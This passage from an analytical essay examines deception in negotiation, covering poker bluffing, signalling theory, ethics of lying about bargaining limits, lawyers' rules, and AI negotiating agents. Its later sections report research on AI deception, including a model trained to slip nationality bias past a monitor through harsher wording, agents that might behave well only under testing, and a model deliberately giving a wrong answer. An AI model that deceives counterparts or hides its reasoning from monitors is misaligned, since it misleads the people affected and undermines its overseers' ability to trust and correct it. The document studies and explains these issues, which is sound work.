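| Hand | Bettor's action | Number of hands | Caller's belief that the hand is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Bets | 50 | 2/3 |
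| Weak | Bets (a bluff) | 25 | 2/3 |
| Weak | Checks | 25 | 0 |

The bluffs themselves break even, winning 1 unit when the caller folds and losing 1 when the caller calls, but they raise what the bettor wins with strong hands. If the bettor never bluffed, a caller who knew this would fold to every bet, and the bettor would average 0.50 units a hand. With the bluffs, the caller sometimes calls a strong hand, and the average rises to 0.75.

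The caller knows all of this and accounts for it correctly. They start 50% confident that the hand is strong and become two-thirds confident when they see a bet, which is right because 50 of the 75 bets come from strong hands. But in the 25 bluffed hands, that adjustment moves them away from the truth, and although they know this happens with a third of bets, they can't tell which ones.

Step 3 therefore conflates two meanings of "false belief". Sobel quotes the economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who say that false beliefs are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". They count a belief as false only if it conflicts with what the listener already knew and with the strategies in play. In this sense the caller never has a false belief, even when they fold the better hand.

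Sobel instead judges each message by the facts at the time the sender sent it. A bettor with a weak hand could have revealed it by checking, but betting left the caller two-thirds confident that the hand was strong. Sobel accepts that a rational receiver is not deceived on average, but still calls the message deceptive.

Sobel's reading is closer to how people use the word "deception". A dealer who assures a buyer that a faulty car is sound has deceived them, even if the buyer knows that a third of the cars on the lot have hidden faults and the price reflects this. The lower price may give the buyer less reason to complain, and choosing to play may do the same for a poker player who is bluffed. But the deception still happened, even if these are reasons to think it was fair.

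### A signal that every deceiver sends

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a stronger version of the defence, using the example of predatory fireflies that copy another species' mating flash. The first predator to flash fools its prey completely. But if every predator comes to flash and the prey adapt, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A firefly that flies towards a predator's flash has raised its estimate of the danger from 1/6 to 1/3, so its beliefs have moved closer to the truth. The essay asks whether the flash is still deceptive once the prey have learned to expect predators.

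Fallis and Lewis argue in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that a bluff everyone expects is not deception. The prey learns from the flash that the patch is not empty, but mates are still twice as likely as predators. They compare this to learning that a ball is not under one of three cups, which can hardly take anyone further from the truth. They admit that the flash seems deceptive, but class it as sneaky behaviour that merely keeps the prey in the dark. Sobel's definition gives the same answer if the predator's only alternative is not to flash, because without a flash the prey would wrongly conclude that the patch was empty.

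This answer does not extend to the poker bluff. Fallis and Lewis also discuss a signal that, like the bluff, raises a receiver's confidence in a falsehood from 1/2 to 2/3, and they say it clearly misleads. They add that deception should be possible in poker even when a player knows that the opponent is engaging in it.

The two cases differ in that every predator flashes, whereas the bettor bets on only half of their weak hands. Bluffing works because the bettor does it only some of the time. If they bet on every weak hand, the caller would learn nothing from a bet, so the caller's confidence would stay at 1/2 and the caller would always call.

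In a comment on the essay, a reader imagines 100 people, of whom 49 are honest and good, 49 are honest and evil, and two are evil liars. You ask one of them, a stranger, whether they are good. If the stranger is one of the liars and says yes, your confidence that they are good rises from 49% to 96%, even if you know exactly how many liars there are. Another reader replies that if evil people are strategic, they will all lie. The answer would then be worthless and would mislead nobody.

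Other cases are harder to classify because they involve more than two possibilities. In another comment, a traveller is looking for something that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of local people point the right way and the rest point the opposite way. The thing is in the north, but an unhelpful local says "south". The traveller now gives north a probability of 1/3, up from 1/4, and south 2/3, and so walks south. The traveller's beliefs have improved on a score based only on the probability of the truth, but worsened on the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across all four directions (0.89 compared with 0.75, where lower is better). Fallis and Lewis take no side on which kind of score is correct, so their approach leaves this case open.

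If a signal meant only what it statistically implies, no signal could be false. The predator's flash, for example, would mean "mate or predator", which is true. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, reply that a signal gets its meaning from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. "Wolf" does not get its meaning from the boy who cries it for fun, even if false alarms are common. "This is a genuine Louis Vuitton" gets its meaning from honest sales, even if street vendors with plastic copies say it more often. On this account, "my minimum is $1.50" would get its meaning from people with no reason to exaggerate, and it would be false when said by a seller who would take $1.00, however many sellers do the same.

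Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, also reject the "mate or predator" reading. They argue that deception functions to produce a false representation in the receiver, which they distinguish from hiding the truth. Fallis and Lewis later changed their verdict on the firefly. Their *Animal deception and the content of signals* proposes a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead and deceive. This weakens the case that a signal isn't deceptive if receivers already allow for it.

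### When talk is cheap

Most of what people say in a haggle is cheap talk, meaning that it neither commits them to a price, as a bid can, nor puts money at risk, as a bet does. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information cheap talk can carry, and *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) summarises their result. In equilibrium, the informed party divides the possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in. The closer the two parties' interests, the more they can communicate. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which messages have no connection with the facts and the listener ignores them. When interests are far enough apart, it is essentially the only equilibrium.

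The rice seller in the earlier example has a minimum of either $1.00 or $1.50. The buyer is 60% confident that it is $1.00, and will offer $1.50 only if that confidence falls below 50%. If saying "I can't go below $1.50" produced the higher offer, every seller with a $1.00 minimum would say it. The buyer would then learn nothing from it and would go back to offering $1.00. So in equilibrium the buyer ignores any remark about the minimum, and the remark neither raises the price nor deceives anyone.

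The defence of expected bluffing is strongest when all sellers are strategic and the buyer fully adjusts for their false minimums, but then the bluff is useless. If a false minimum still gets one of these sellers a better price, the buyer cannot have fully adjusted for it.

The result changes if some sellers are honest. Suppose 60 of 100 sellers have a minimum of $1.00 and 40 have a minimum of $1.50. Half of the 60 always admit to $1.00 on principle, and the other 30 claim $1.50. Of the 70 sellers who claim $1.50, 30 are therefore lying. When the buyer hears that claim, their confidence that the minimum is $1.00 falls from 60% to 43%, so they offer $1.50. The buyer knows these numbers and reasons perfectly, but each of the 30 liars still misleads them and gains 50 cents. Sobel describes a similar result by Morgan and Stocken, in which unbiased speakers make biased ones more credible and give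 them more room to deceive.

How well the defence works depends on what the listener can tell about the speaker. Skyrms and Barrett expect no information to pass when the listener can see that the two sides' interests conflict, but they see room for deception when the listener can't see this. They add that many real cases may lie in between. A buyer in a bazaar knows that the seller wants a high price, but often doesn't know whether this seller is candid.

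### Listeners who take words literally

The listeners so far have all discounted what they hear by the right amount, but real listeners often don't. Crawford notes that equilibrium theory cannot explain why deception so often works between open enemies. Before D-Day, for example, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans had good reason to distrust what their enemy let them see, but they overdefended Calais anyway, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford admits that the real history was much more complicated.

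Crawford's explanation begins with the idea that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first work out its literal meaning and only then think about the speaker's motives. Most stop after a step or two of this reasoning. Models of this kind are called level-*k* models, where *k* is the number of steps. In the rice example, a seller who expects the buyer to take the message literally might overstate their minimum by 50 cents. A buyer who anticipates this deducts 50 cents. A seller who anticipates the deduction overstates by a dollar, and so on.

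The buyer estimates the seller's minimum correctly only if the deduction matches the exaggeration. A literal buyer overestimates an exaggerating seller's minimum by 50 cents, and a suspicious buyer underestimates a candid seller's by the same amount. A deceiver can even use a true message to mislead someone who expects a lie. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lies in wait for the fleeing Cao Cao on one of two roads and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick to keep him off that road, takes it, and is caught.

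Experiments by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, which Crawford describes, show the same tendencies in people. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a number to a receiver, who then chose a number. Receivers did best by matching the true number. Senders did best when the receiver's choice was higher than the true number by zero, one or two, depending on the version of the game. When this gap was zero, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When it was two, the only equilibria were babbling equilibria, in which receivers ignore the message and choose 3. In practice, senders exaggerated, but their messages still rose with the true number. Receivers believed the messages more than they should have, even given the information the messages contained.

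Crawford's 2003 model mixes such people with fully sophisticated players. When sophisticated players are common, the outcome is the same as if nobody had sent a message. When they are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind of naive listener. Sophisticated listeners can then lose too, because they have to guess which kind of sender they are facing.

The same sentence can therefore deceive one listener without deceiving another. Sobel makes this point about a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which senders exaggerate. Receivers who know how much senders exaggerate can work out the truth, but the message deceives any who take it literally. Their beliefs are false even by the strict standard under which a poker bluff is not deception, because they conflict with how senders behave.

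Step 2 of the defence is a factual claim about a particular counterpart, so it needs evidence. It is most plausible for experienced people who deal with each other repeatedly, and less so for strangers in an unfamiliar market. Crawford suggests that with enough repetition even very simple players can learn to play an equilibrium. The claim also fits poorly with how Facebook trained its agents, because their training partner was frozen and could not learn to discount what they said. A first-time buyer, or a language model bargaining for one, may believe a seller who says "I can't go below $1.50", even if a more experienced buyer would not.

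## What bargaining conventions and the law allow

Negotiators who forgive a false claim about the other side's limit but not an invented rival buyer usually explain the difference by convention. Bargainers know that claims about limits need not be true, so nobody is entitled to rely on them, but they expect honesty about other facts. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether such a convention can excuse a lie. American rules for lawyers distinguish between the two kinds of claim in roughly the same way.

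### Business as poker

Albert Carr began the modern argument in 1968 with an article in the *Harvard Business Review*. In passages collected in Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* (2006), he writes that business has "game ethics", which differ from the ethics of religion. Poker players may bluff even a friend, and nobody thinks worse of poker for rewarding cunning. Carr concluded that nobody should think worse of business for having its own standards either.

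The philosopher Thomas Carson also defends some bluffing but finds the poker analogy misleading. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), he points out that poker players mostly bluff without words, by raising on a weak hand or looking pleased with a bad card, whereas people in business often make false statements. Carr could reply that raising on a weak hand misleads an opponent just as well as a false statement would.

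Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021), objects that a poker game usually affects only the people at the table. If a drug company pays too much for a packaging machine because the seller lied, patients and taxpayers, who never agreed to play, may pay more for medicines. But they would also pay more if the seller had got the same price by honest stubbornness, so the objection applies to hard bargaining as well as to lying.

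A bigger weakness is that negotiators can't tell from the poker analogy which lies are allowed. Poker players may bluff about their cards but may not mark them, and inventing a rival buyer could be compared to either. Later writers therefore focused on lies about reservation prices.

### Carson on warranting the truth

Carson describes a house seller who would accept $80,000 but tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price they will take. Dictionaries define a lie as a false statement meant to deceive, which would make this a lie. Carson rejects that definition because of cases like a witness who gives false testimony about a crime that a camera recorded. The witness knows nobody will believe the testimony and doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but is surely lying.

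Carson instead counts a deliberate false statement as a lie only if the speaker warrants it, that is, implicitly guarantees that it is true. Speakers normally give this guarantee, but not in every setting. Players of the board game Risk, for example, do not guarantee what they tell each other about their plans. Carson thinks that negotiators in American society rarely guarantee what they say about their limits, so the house seller is probably not lying. The seller is still lying under Sobel's definition, which depends only on a statement's accepted meaning.

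Carson thinks a seller who misstates their limit needs a justification even if the statement isn't a lie, because it misleads the buyer. Misstating a limit is usually permissible, as a kind of self-defence, if there is good reason to think the other side is doing the same. Otherwise it is usually wrong. Since the practice is so common, negotiators may presume that a counterpart's stated limit is false unless they have evidence to the contrary. This presumption does not extend to a counterpart who has not stated a limit.

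Sherwood argues that the self-defence justification for lying almost never applies. A negotiator who recognises a lie has nothing to defend against, and one who is deceived doesn't know to defend themselves. Carson replies that people may believe the other side's false claim about its limit for a few minutes, and in that time make a rash offer or reveal how badly they need the deal. Sherwood considers such cases marginal and reports that Carson later conceded that self-defence seldom justifies lying in negotiations.

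Sherwood's dilemma leaves out people who are unsure whether they are being lied to. The rice buyer who knew that some sellers were lying about their minimum price had good reason to suspect every seller, and still overpaid the liars. Sherwood's other point, that a lie told in return may not undo the harm, is harder to answer.

### Consent and the risk of being lied to

Some defenders of bluffing say that negotiators tacitly consent to it. Sherwood tests this with a salesman, Zach, who falsely tells a customer that other buyers are interested and that the boss will not allow a discount. If the customer had consented to such lies, Zach could make the consent explicit by adding that all this may or may not be true. But then the customer would have no reason to listen, so Zach can't be relying on such consent.

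Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, replies that people can consent to lies without making the lies useless. Someone could agree to hear one lie in the next five minutes without knowing which statement it will be. People also happily play the parlour game Liar, Liar, whose rules require them to lie.

Strudler nevertheless doubts that negotiators have consented to being lied to. Accepting a lift from someone who sometimes drives drunk doesn't mean agreeing to be driven by them when they're drunk, and walking into a car showroom doesn't mean agreeing to the salesperson's lies. Strudler thinks some of these lies are excused instead because negotiators assume the risk of hearing them. A puritan who announces that nobody may lie to them and then joins a poker game has refused consent, but can't reasonably complain about a bluff.

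People assume a risk in this sense only if they expose themselves to it knowingly and voluntarily, and only if it is fair to impose it on them. A buyer who does not know that sellers misstate their limits does not meet the first condition. The second rules out lies about important features of the deal, since buyers can hardly get a fair bargain if they are wrong about what they are buying.

Strudler thinks it is usually fair to expose the other side to the risk of false limits because they help solve a shared problem. Both sides would gain from exchanging some information about their limits, but whoever is candid first may be exploited. Exaggerating a limit lets a negotiator hint at the real one while staying protected. For example, when Strudler asked a taxi driver in Madrid to move ten boxes, the driver said there were far too many, meaning to start haggling over an unusually high fare.

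The story is a better argument against the practice than for it. Strudler believed the driver, paid the fare so far and rented a car, and the driver left cursing. Strudler learned nothing useful from the lie, and the driver lost the job, because the two did not share a bargaining convention. Sherwood adds that negotiators can convey value without lying, for example by describing what makes their product good.

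Negotiators can also refuse to discuss their limits, which Carson thinks needs no defence. But they have to do so consistently. If a seller reveals the limit when it is high and stays silent when it is low, buyers will learn that silence means a low limit.

In *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* (1991), Dees and Cramton base the duty of honesty on trust that others will follow the same rules, so the duty weakens when a negotiator has no grounds for that trust. Sherwood objects that this lets a negotiator lie first to someone who may have been about to tell the truth. Dees and Cramton do not regard such lies as harmless, and in *Deception and Mutual Trust* (1995) they reject Strudler's view that deception about one's own limit is no cause for regret.

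### How far negotiators share the convention

These arguments assume that people treat lies about their bargaining limits differently from other lies. Sherwood reviews a survey by Mitchell and Chan in which 240 people in Britain judged fifty kinds of questionable consumer behaviour, six of which involved lying. They judged lying about one's finances while negotiating for a new car more leniently than every other lie except lying about one's age to buy a beer. They thought it less wrong, for example, than telling a waiter that good soup tastes funny.

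The best-known questionnaire about bargaining tactics is the SINS scale, which Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue published in 2000. Respondents rated how appropriate each tactic was on a scale from 1 to 7. They found traditional competitive bargaining, such as an inflated opening demand, more acceptable than misrepresenting information or making false promises.

In a simulation by Aquino and Becker, which Sherwood also describes, 96 business students played a vehicle manufacturer buying a part that would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, 55% lied, 43% concealed the answer and 2% told the truth. Those who lied misled the supplier about what it was getting, which the convention is supposed to forbid. In a study of 1,583 students in eight countries by Triandis and colleagues, at least 80% in every country misstated how much their factory could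 produce. The fact that many people tell a certain lie is therefore weak evidence that their counterparts accept it.

### The rule for American lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that most states use as the basis for their own. Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from telling third parties anything they know to be false about the law or about a material fact. According to Comment 2, some statements ordinarily don't count as material fact under accepted negotiating conventions. These include estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement. A lawyer whose client would accept $100,000 may therefore say that the client wants at least $150,000.

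Dolak, in *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, lists four justifications for the exemption:

- A limit is an intention and not a fact.
- Clients set their limits partly by guessing what the other side will pay, so the limits move during the talks.
- A ban would be unworkable in negotiations.
- Such lies are hard to detect, so a ban would put scrupulous lawyers at a disadvantage.

The first reason is weak because, as the English judge Lord Justice Bowen remarked in 1885, the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". The second reason explains why a limit may change, but not why a lawyer may misstate it today. The practical reasons are better, though one lawyer who disagreed with Dolak suggested simply telling the other side that the client's limit is confidential.

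In 2006, the ABA's ethics committee applied the rule in Formal Opinion 06-439. According to the ABA Journal's *Rules Of The Game*, the committee described permitted "puffing" as statements that parties would not ordinarily be expected to justifiably rely on. Lawyers may play down a client's willingness to compromise or exaggerate the strength of a case. But a company's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when it would cost $20.

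The committee also warned that careless wording can turn a permitted bluff into a false statement of fact. A lawyer may say that a client doesn't wish to pay more than $50 even if the client's board has authorised more, but may not say that the board has formally rejected any higher figure. Zach's claim that the boss would not allow a discount is also a false statement of fact, although a lawyer in Zach's place could have said that the firm did not want to give one.

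California's Formal Opinion 2015-194 considers a hypothetical claim by someone injured in a road accident. California had not yet adopted Rule 4.1, but its ethics committee reached much the same conclusions under other rules against dishonesty.

| What the lawyer conveys | The truth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An eyewitness saw the defendant texting while driving | The lawyer has found no eyewitness | Forbidden, as a false statement of fact |
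| The plaintiff's salary before the accident | It was lower | Forbidden, because it inflates the claim for lost wages |
| The least the plaintiff will accept | The plaintiff would accept less | Allowed, because the other side should not rely on it |
| The limit of the defendant's insurance | It is much higher | Forbidden, because it misstates the money available |
| The defendant will file for bankruptcy after losing | The defendant has no such plan and is not eligible | Forbidden, though a lawyer who honestly thought it possible could say that it might happen |
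| The plaintiff will lose future earnings | The plaintiff has a new job that pays $25,000 more than the old one | Forbidden, because the claim implies that there is no such job |

The bankruptcy threat shows how narrow the exemption is, because the threat concerns the defendant's intentions but not what settlement the defendant would accept. California has since adopted its own Rule 4.1 with a similar comment, as the Bar Association of San Francisco explains.

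The rule allows some lies, forbids some palters (true but misleading statements), and allows withholding in some cases but not others. Todd (2016), in *D.C. Rule 4.1*, imagines a lawyer negotiating a one-year contract for an opera singer who would accept $175,000. The lawyer may lie that the singer will not take a penny less than $200,000. When asked what the singer earned for the same role abroad, however, the lawyer may not palter by answering "close to 150,000", which is true in the foreign currency but was worth only $75,000. The lawyer also may not keep quiet about an illness that will end the singer's career within about six months, because the other side is paying for a year of singing. The opera house's lawyer has heard that a developer might buy the building, but may keep quiet about it because the sale is only a possibility.

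Even lawyers find the rule confusing. Todd describes a survey by Hinshaw and Alberts that asked more than 700 lawyers about a client who wanted to hide a material fact in a fraudulent settlement scheme. Half would have refused both of the client's requests, nearly a third would have agreed to at least one, and the rest were unsure. Many failed to recognise that the fact was material or that leaving it out was a misrepresentation.

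States also differ in what they forbid. Minnesota's *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, forbids any knowingly false statement of fact, whether or not it is material. According to an essay from the American Inns of Court (2016), the legal scholar Gerald Wetlaufer believes legal practice needs a broader ethics than the model rules provide.

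### Why an invented rival is different

If a limit is exempt because nobody may justifiably rely on it, a good reason for that rule is that buyers can judge a price without knowing the seller's limit. A buyer who values the rice at $2.00 and pays $1.50 still gains 50 cents, even if the seller would have taken $1.00. But if the seller has hidden that the rice is mouldy, the buyer may have paid $1.50 for something worthless. The claim that everyone lies about limits is a weaker justification. It is circular, since negotiators could have adopted a convention of refusing to answer.

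An invented rival buyer is harder to classify because it doesn't change what the rice is worth either. Much like a false limit, it persuades the buyer that a low offer will fail. Carson recalls haggling over a used car when a second salesman picked up a telephone across the nearly empty showroom. The first salesman's desk phone rang at once, and he greeted a "Mr. Smith" who was supposedly offering $3,500 for the same car.

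Dolak says that a lawyer may not misstate another party's offer, because an offer is a fact and is usually material. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* prohibits false claims that are specific and verifiable. A court can find out whether a named bidder existed more easily than it can find out the lowest price a seller would have accepted. Buyers also have more reason to believe a detailed report of an offer than a vague claim about the seller's lowest price.

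Courts have not applied this distinction consistently. In 1952, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had invented an offer from a rival tenant, but Sherwood notes that very few courts have found it fraudulent to invent outside interest. Business negotiators have no general duty of good faith under American law, as Shell explains in *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?* (1991).

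### Consumers, children and other AI systems

Consumer law judges a practice by its likely effect on consumers. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something material when they act reasonably in the circumstances. The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices uses a similar test based on the average consumer, and covers presentations that deceive even though the information is factually correct. Neither test requires an intention to deceive.

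Rule 4.1 applies only to lawyers who know that a statement is false, but a company can break consumer law when its AI sales agent misleads customers, even if the agent doesn't know that what it says is false. Whether a false "lowest price" claim breaks consumer law may depend on the setting. Someone haggling at a flea market expects such claims, but a person who asks a shop's chatbot for its best price may reasonably take the answer as the shop's policy.

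A child has even less reason to know the convention. The Commission judges practices aimed at children from a child's point of view, and Strudler's first condition would also exclude most children. Carson similarly concludes that a naive adolescent buying a used car has not consented to hearing lies.

When the counterpart is another AI system, it is more useful to ask what its principal knew. A trading firm that has tested how its purchasing agent responds to false limits, and then uses it in a market where they are common, has accepted the risk, much as a puritan who sits down at a poker table accepts that others will bluff. Someone who asks a phone assistant to find a second-hand bicycle probably hasn't accepted that risk, and the assistant may believe whatever the seller writes. The seller usually can't tell which kind of buyer it is dealing with.

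Dees and Cramton's principle relaxes the duty of honesty when a negotiator has no reason to trust the other side. A seller has little reason to trust an unfamiliar bot, so the principle could excuse deceiving it even if the bot is very trusting. Carson's rule protects such a bot better, because a seller has no excuse for stating a false limit if the buyer hasn't stated one. Developers could automatically check the transcript for a limit stated by the buyer.

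Some AI developers set a stricter standard than the lawyers' rule. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but not represent that party's interests. It should also basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, which rules out paltering too. A Claude model selling rice for someone who would accept $1.00 should therefore not claim a minimum of $1.50, but it may decline to reveal the real minimum.

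The constitution exempts performative statements, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own sincere claims, such as lines in a role-play. Someone who shares Carson's view might count false claims about a negotiator's limits as performative. That would be hard to justify when the buyer has not agreed to a game and the seller's agent hopes to be believed. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec word their default rule against lying in terms of misleading the user, so they give a model less guidance about what it may tell a counterpart on the user's behalf.

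## Belief and intention in a trained agent

Rule 4.1 applies only to statements that a lawyer knows to be false, and philosophers usually say that deceiving someone requires an intention to do so. To apply either standard to an AI negotiator, we need an account of what it would mean for a program to know or intend something. Asking the program is little help, because an agent that lies about its minimum price might also lie about its intentions. The alternative is to look at its choices, including those it would have made in other circumstances.

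### Reading belief and intention from choices

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues built a definition of deception on this idea. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate the definition and test it on two small games. They use structural causal games, which represent a game as a diagram. The nodes are chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs. Arrows show which nodes causally affect which others, so a researcher can change one node, for example by fixing what one player does, and work out how the other nodes would change.

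A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes φ, and φ is false.
- S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ was false. It intends an outcome if it chose one policy over another to bring that outcome about. This is the case if the agent would be willing to switch to the other policy were the outcome guaranteed.

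In one of the games, S is an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which it is, but T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees which and then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T does not attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak army gets 2 points by defending, but only 1 by retreating, because T then attacks. Since weak and strong armies both defend, T cannot tell them apart, but holding back is the right choice nine times out of ten.

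Suppose S is weak. T holds back, just as it would if it had seen a strong army, but it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. Under the definition, T therefore falsely believes that S is strong. If T had been certain not to attack, S would have retreated and collected 3 points, so S defended in order to prevent the attack. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so it does not act on a belief that it is strong. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T.

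The definition treats belief as all or nothing. T counts as believing that S is strong even though T is only 90% confident and knows that weak armies defend too. By the same test, a poker player who folds the better hand has a false belief even if they know exactly how often their opponent bluffs. The definition also does not require S to create the false belief. T was 90% confident before S acted and remained so after seeing S defend, so S only kept T from learning the truth.

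Sahbane and colleagues found that a signaller trained on this game learned the deceptive policy, but learned the honest one when they removed the signaller's influence on T during training. In their other game, the signaller could earn points only by influencing T, so it learned nothing without that influence. Negotiation is more like the second game, since an agent that cannot influence its counterpart has no way to get a better deal.

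### The worthless books again

In the Facebook dialogue, S is the agent and T is the human. The proposition φ is that the books are worth something to the agent, and T's decision is to accept the deal that gives the agent both hats.

To test for intention, suppose the human would give up both hats whatever the agent said. The agent uses rollouts to rank messages by their simulated scores, so if every message led to 10 points, asking for the books would have no advantage over asking for the hats. The agent's choice therefore depends on what it predicts the human will do, which is enough for intention in this thin sense.

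A version without rollouts is harder to judge because training has already fixed its policy. Guaranteeing it the hats in one conversation would not change its messages, but retraining it against partners who always gave up the hats could. Sahbane and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions had different effects. A trained policy may adapt this way only through further training, so it is unclear whether the intention belongs to the agent or to the training process.

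The intention condition does little to distinguish deception from ordinary bargaining, because a candid negotiator who asks for the hats also intends to get the other side's agreement.

The human's belief matters more. They scored 6 points and would have scored 8 by holding out for one hat. If they would have held out had they known that the books were worthless to the agent, they had a false belief in the required sense. If they would have taken the 6 points anyway, they had no belief about the books by this definition, even if they would have told an interviewer that the agent seemed to want the books. The transcript does not show which is true.

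The condition on the agent's belief is almost too easy to meet. A researcher could rerun the opening with different values for the books. If the agent asks for them only when they are worthless, it does not believe they are valuable. If it asks for them whatever they are worth, it has no belief about their value, so it also meets the condition. The definition therefore treats an agent that conceals its values the same as one that ignores them, though most people would see a difference.

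The agent deceived the human if the human would have bargained differently with better information. Lewis and colleagues set a stricter standard. They wrote that deceit, which children learn relatively late, "requires hypothesising the other agent's beliefs". Rollouts involve no hypothesis about those beliefs.

### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind adapt a classification of animal deception to AI in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A central question in the paper is whether an agent uses the other party's beliefs.

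In passive deception, something misleads others without doing anything in particular. A stick insect, for example, cannot help looking like a twig. An AI example is an image generator trained to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

Conditioned deception is a response to a cue. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then run out and play. This misleads its owner, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Similarly, a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.

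In tactical deception, an agent acts because of how it expects the action to affect someone else's beliefs. Bluffing in poker is an example, because the bluffer would act differently if they thought the opponent had seen their cards.

Smith and colleagues suggest testing which kind of deception the dog is engaged in by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit. The same would be true of a seller's agent that keeps claiming a minimum of $1.50 to a buyer who has seen its instructions. If the agent dropped the claim, that would be some evidence of tactical deception, although it might just have learned to respond to another cue.

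Smith and colleagues focus on the tactical kind because it is the hardest to correct. Developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away, but an agent that reasons about its overseers might behave well only while they are testing it.

The Facebook agent with rollouts does not fit neatly into any of these classes. It did more than respond to a cue, since it looked ahead, but it predicted replies and scores rather than beliefs. Smith and colleagues describe something similar in chess. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. The search finds each attack separately, so the program need not have any internal feature that represents a discovered attack.

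### Why examples are hard to label

Researchers who want to detect tactical deception need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not have enough of these, for three reasons.

A reflex can look like a strategy. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another copy used the summaries to decide who got a loan. The researchers biased the data so that the model earned reward for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The trained model described applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor and still signalled to the second copy which applicants to reject.

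The model might have worked out how to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without representing why. Smith and colleagues expect that it acquired a habit, because the task was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell. They recommend testing the model in closely related situations, varying what it has reason to believe, to see whether its behaviour changes.

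A false statement may also be part of a role. Smith and colleagues examined MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models under pressure contradict what they know. In one scenario, the model is an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, which MASK would label dishonest. But its answer also described its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as a novel would. Gemini may have been writing for readers who would know the answer was fiction, as an actor performs for an audience that knows the play is fiction.

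Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether they would expect prompts like these in real use. All except Gemma, the smallest, found most sets of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts written by real developers. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom did so for the real ones. These answers do not prove that it saw the scenario as fiction while answering the President, because the question itself may have prompted the suspicion.

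In another test, a user says that a correct answer to a biology question will help them build a weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then added that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted the user to believe the wrong answer would not have admitted it was wrong. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still giving a letter as instructed, or it may have tried to deceive the user and failed to conceal it.

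Most experiments on AI negotiators also give the model a role, such as a seller with a minimum price of $1.00. If the buyer is another program in a test, the model's false claims may be only role-play. That is a much weaker excuse when the buyer is a real customer who has not agreed to role-play.

The remaining difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Its claims to be Qwen were false and contradicted what it says about itself in other conversations, so they look like lies. The researchers then told the model to stop role-playing and describe itself. Gemini almost always gave its real identity when this followed a MASK scenario, but after the Qwen prompt it kept saying that it was Qwen. Only strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks could change its answer.

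Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its answer an honest mistake. When told to stop role-playing, Gemini easily dropped the identity if the prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen", and it also dropped obviously fictional identities. They therefore rejected the explanation that it was merely obeying its instructions. The comparison with pretending supports their conclusion but does not settle the question, because a model told that it *is* Qwen might take the order to stop role-playing as irrelevant, since it was never told to pretend.

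Suppose a rice seller who would accept $1.00 tells their agent that the minimum is $1.50, and the agent repeats this to a buyer. The seller has deceived the buyer through an agent that passed on what it was told. If the seller had instead given the agent the true minimum and asked for a good price, the same claim would contradict information in the agent's prompt. A transcript of the conversation with the buyer would look identical in both cases.

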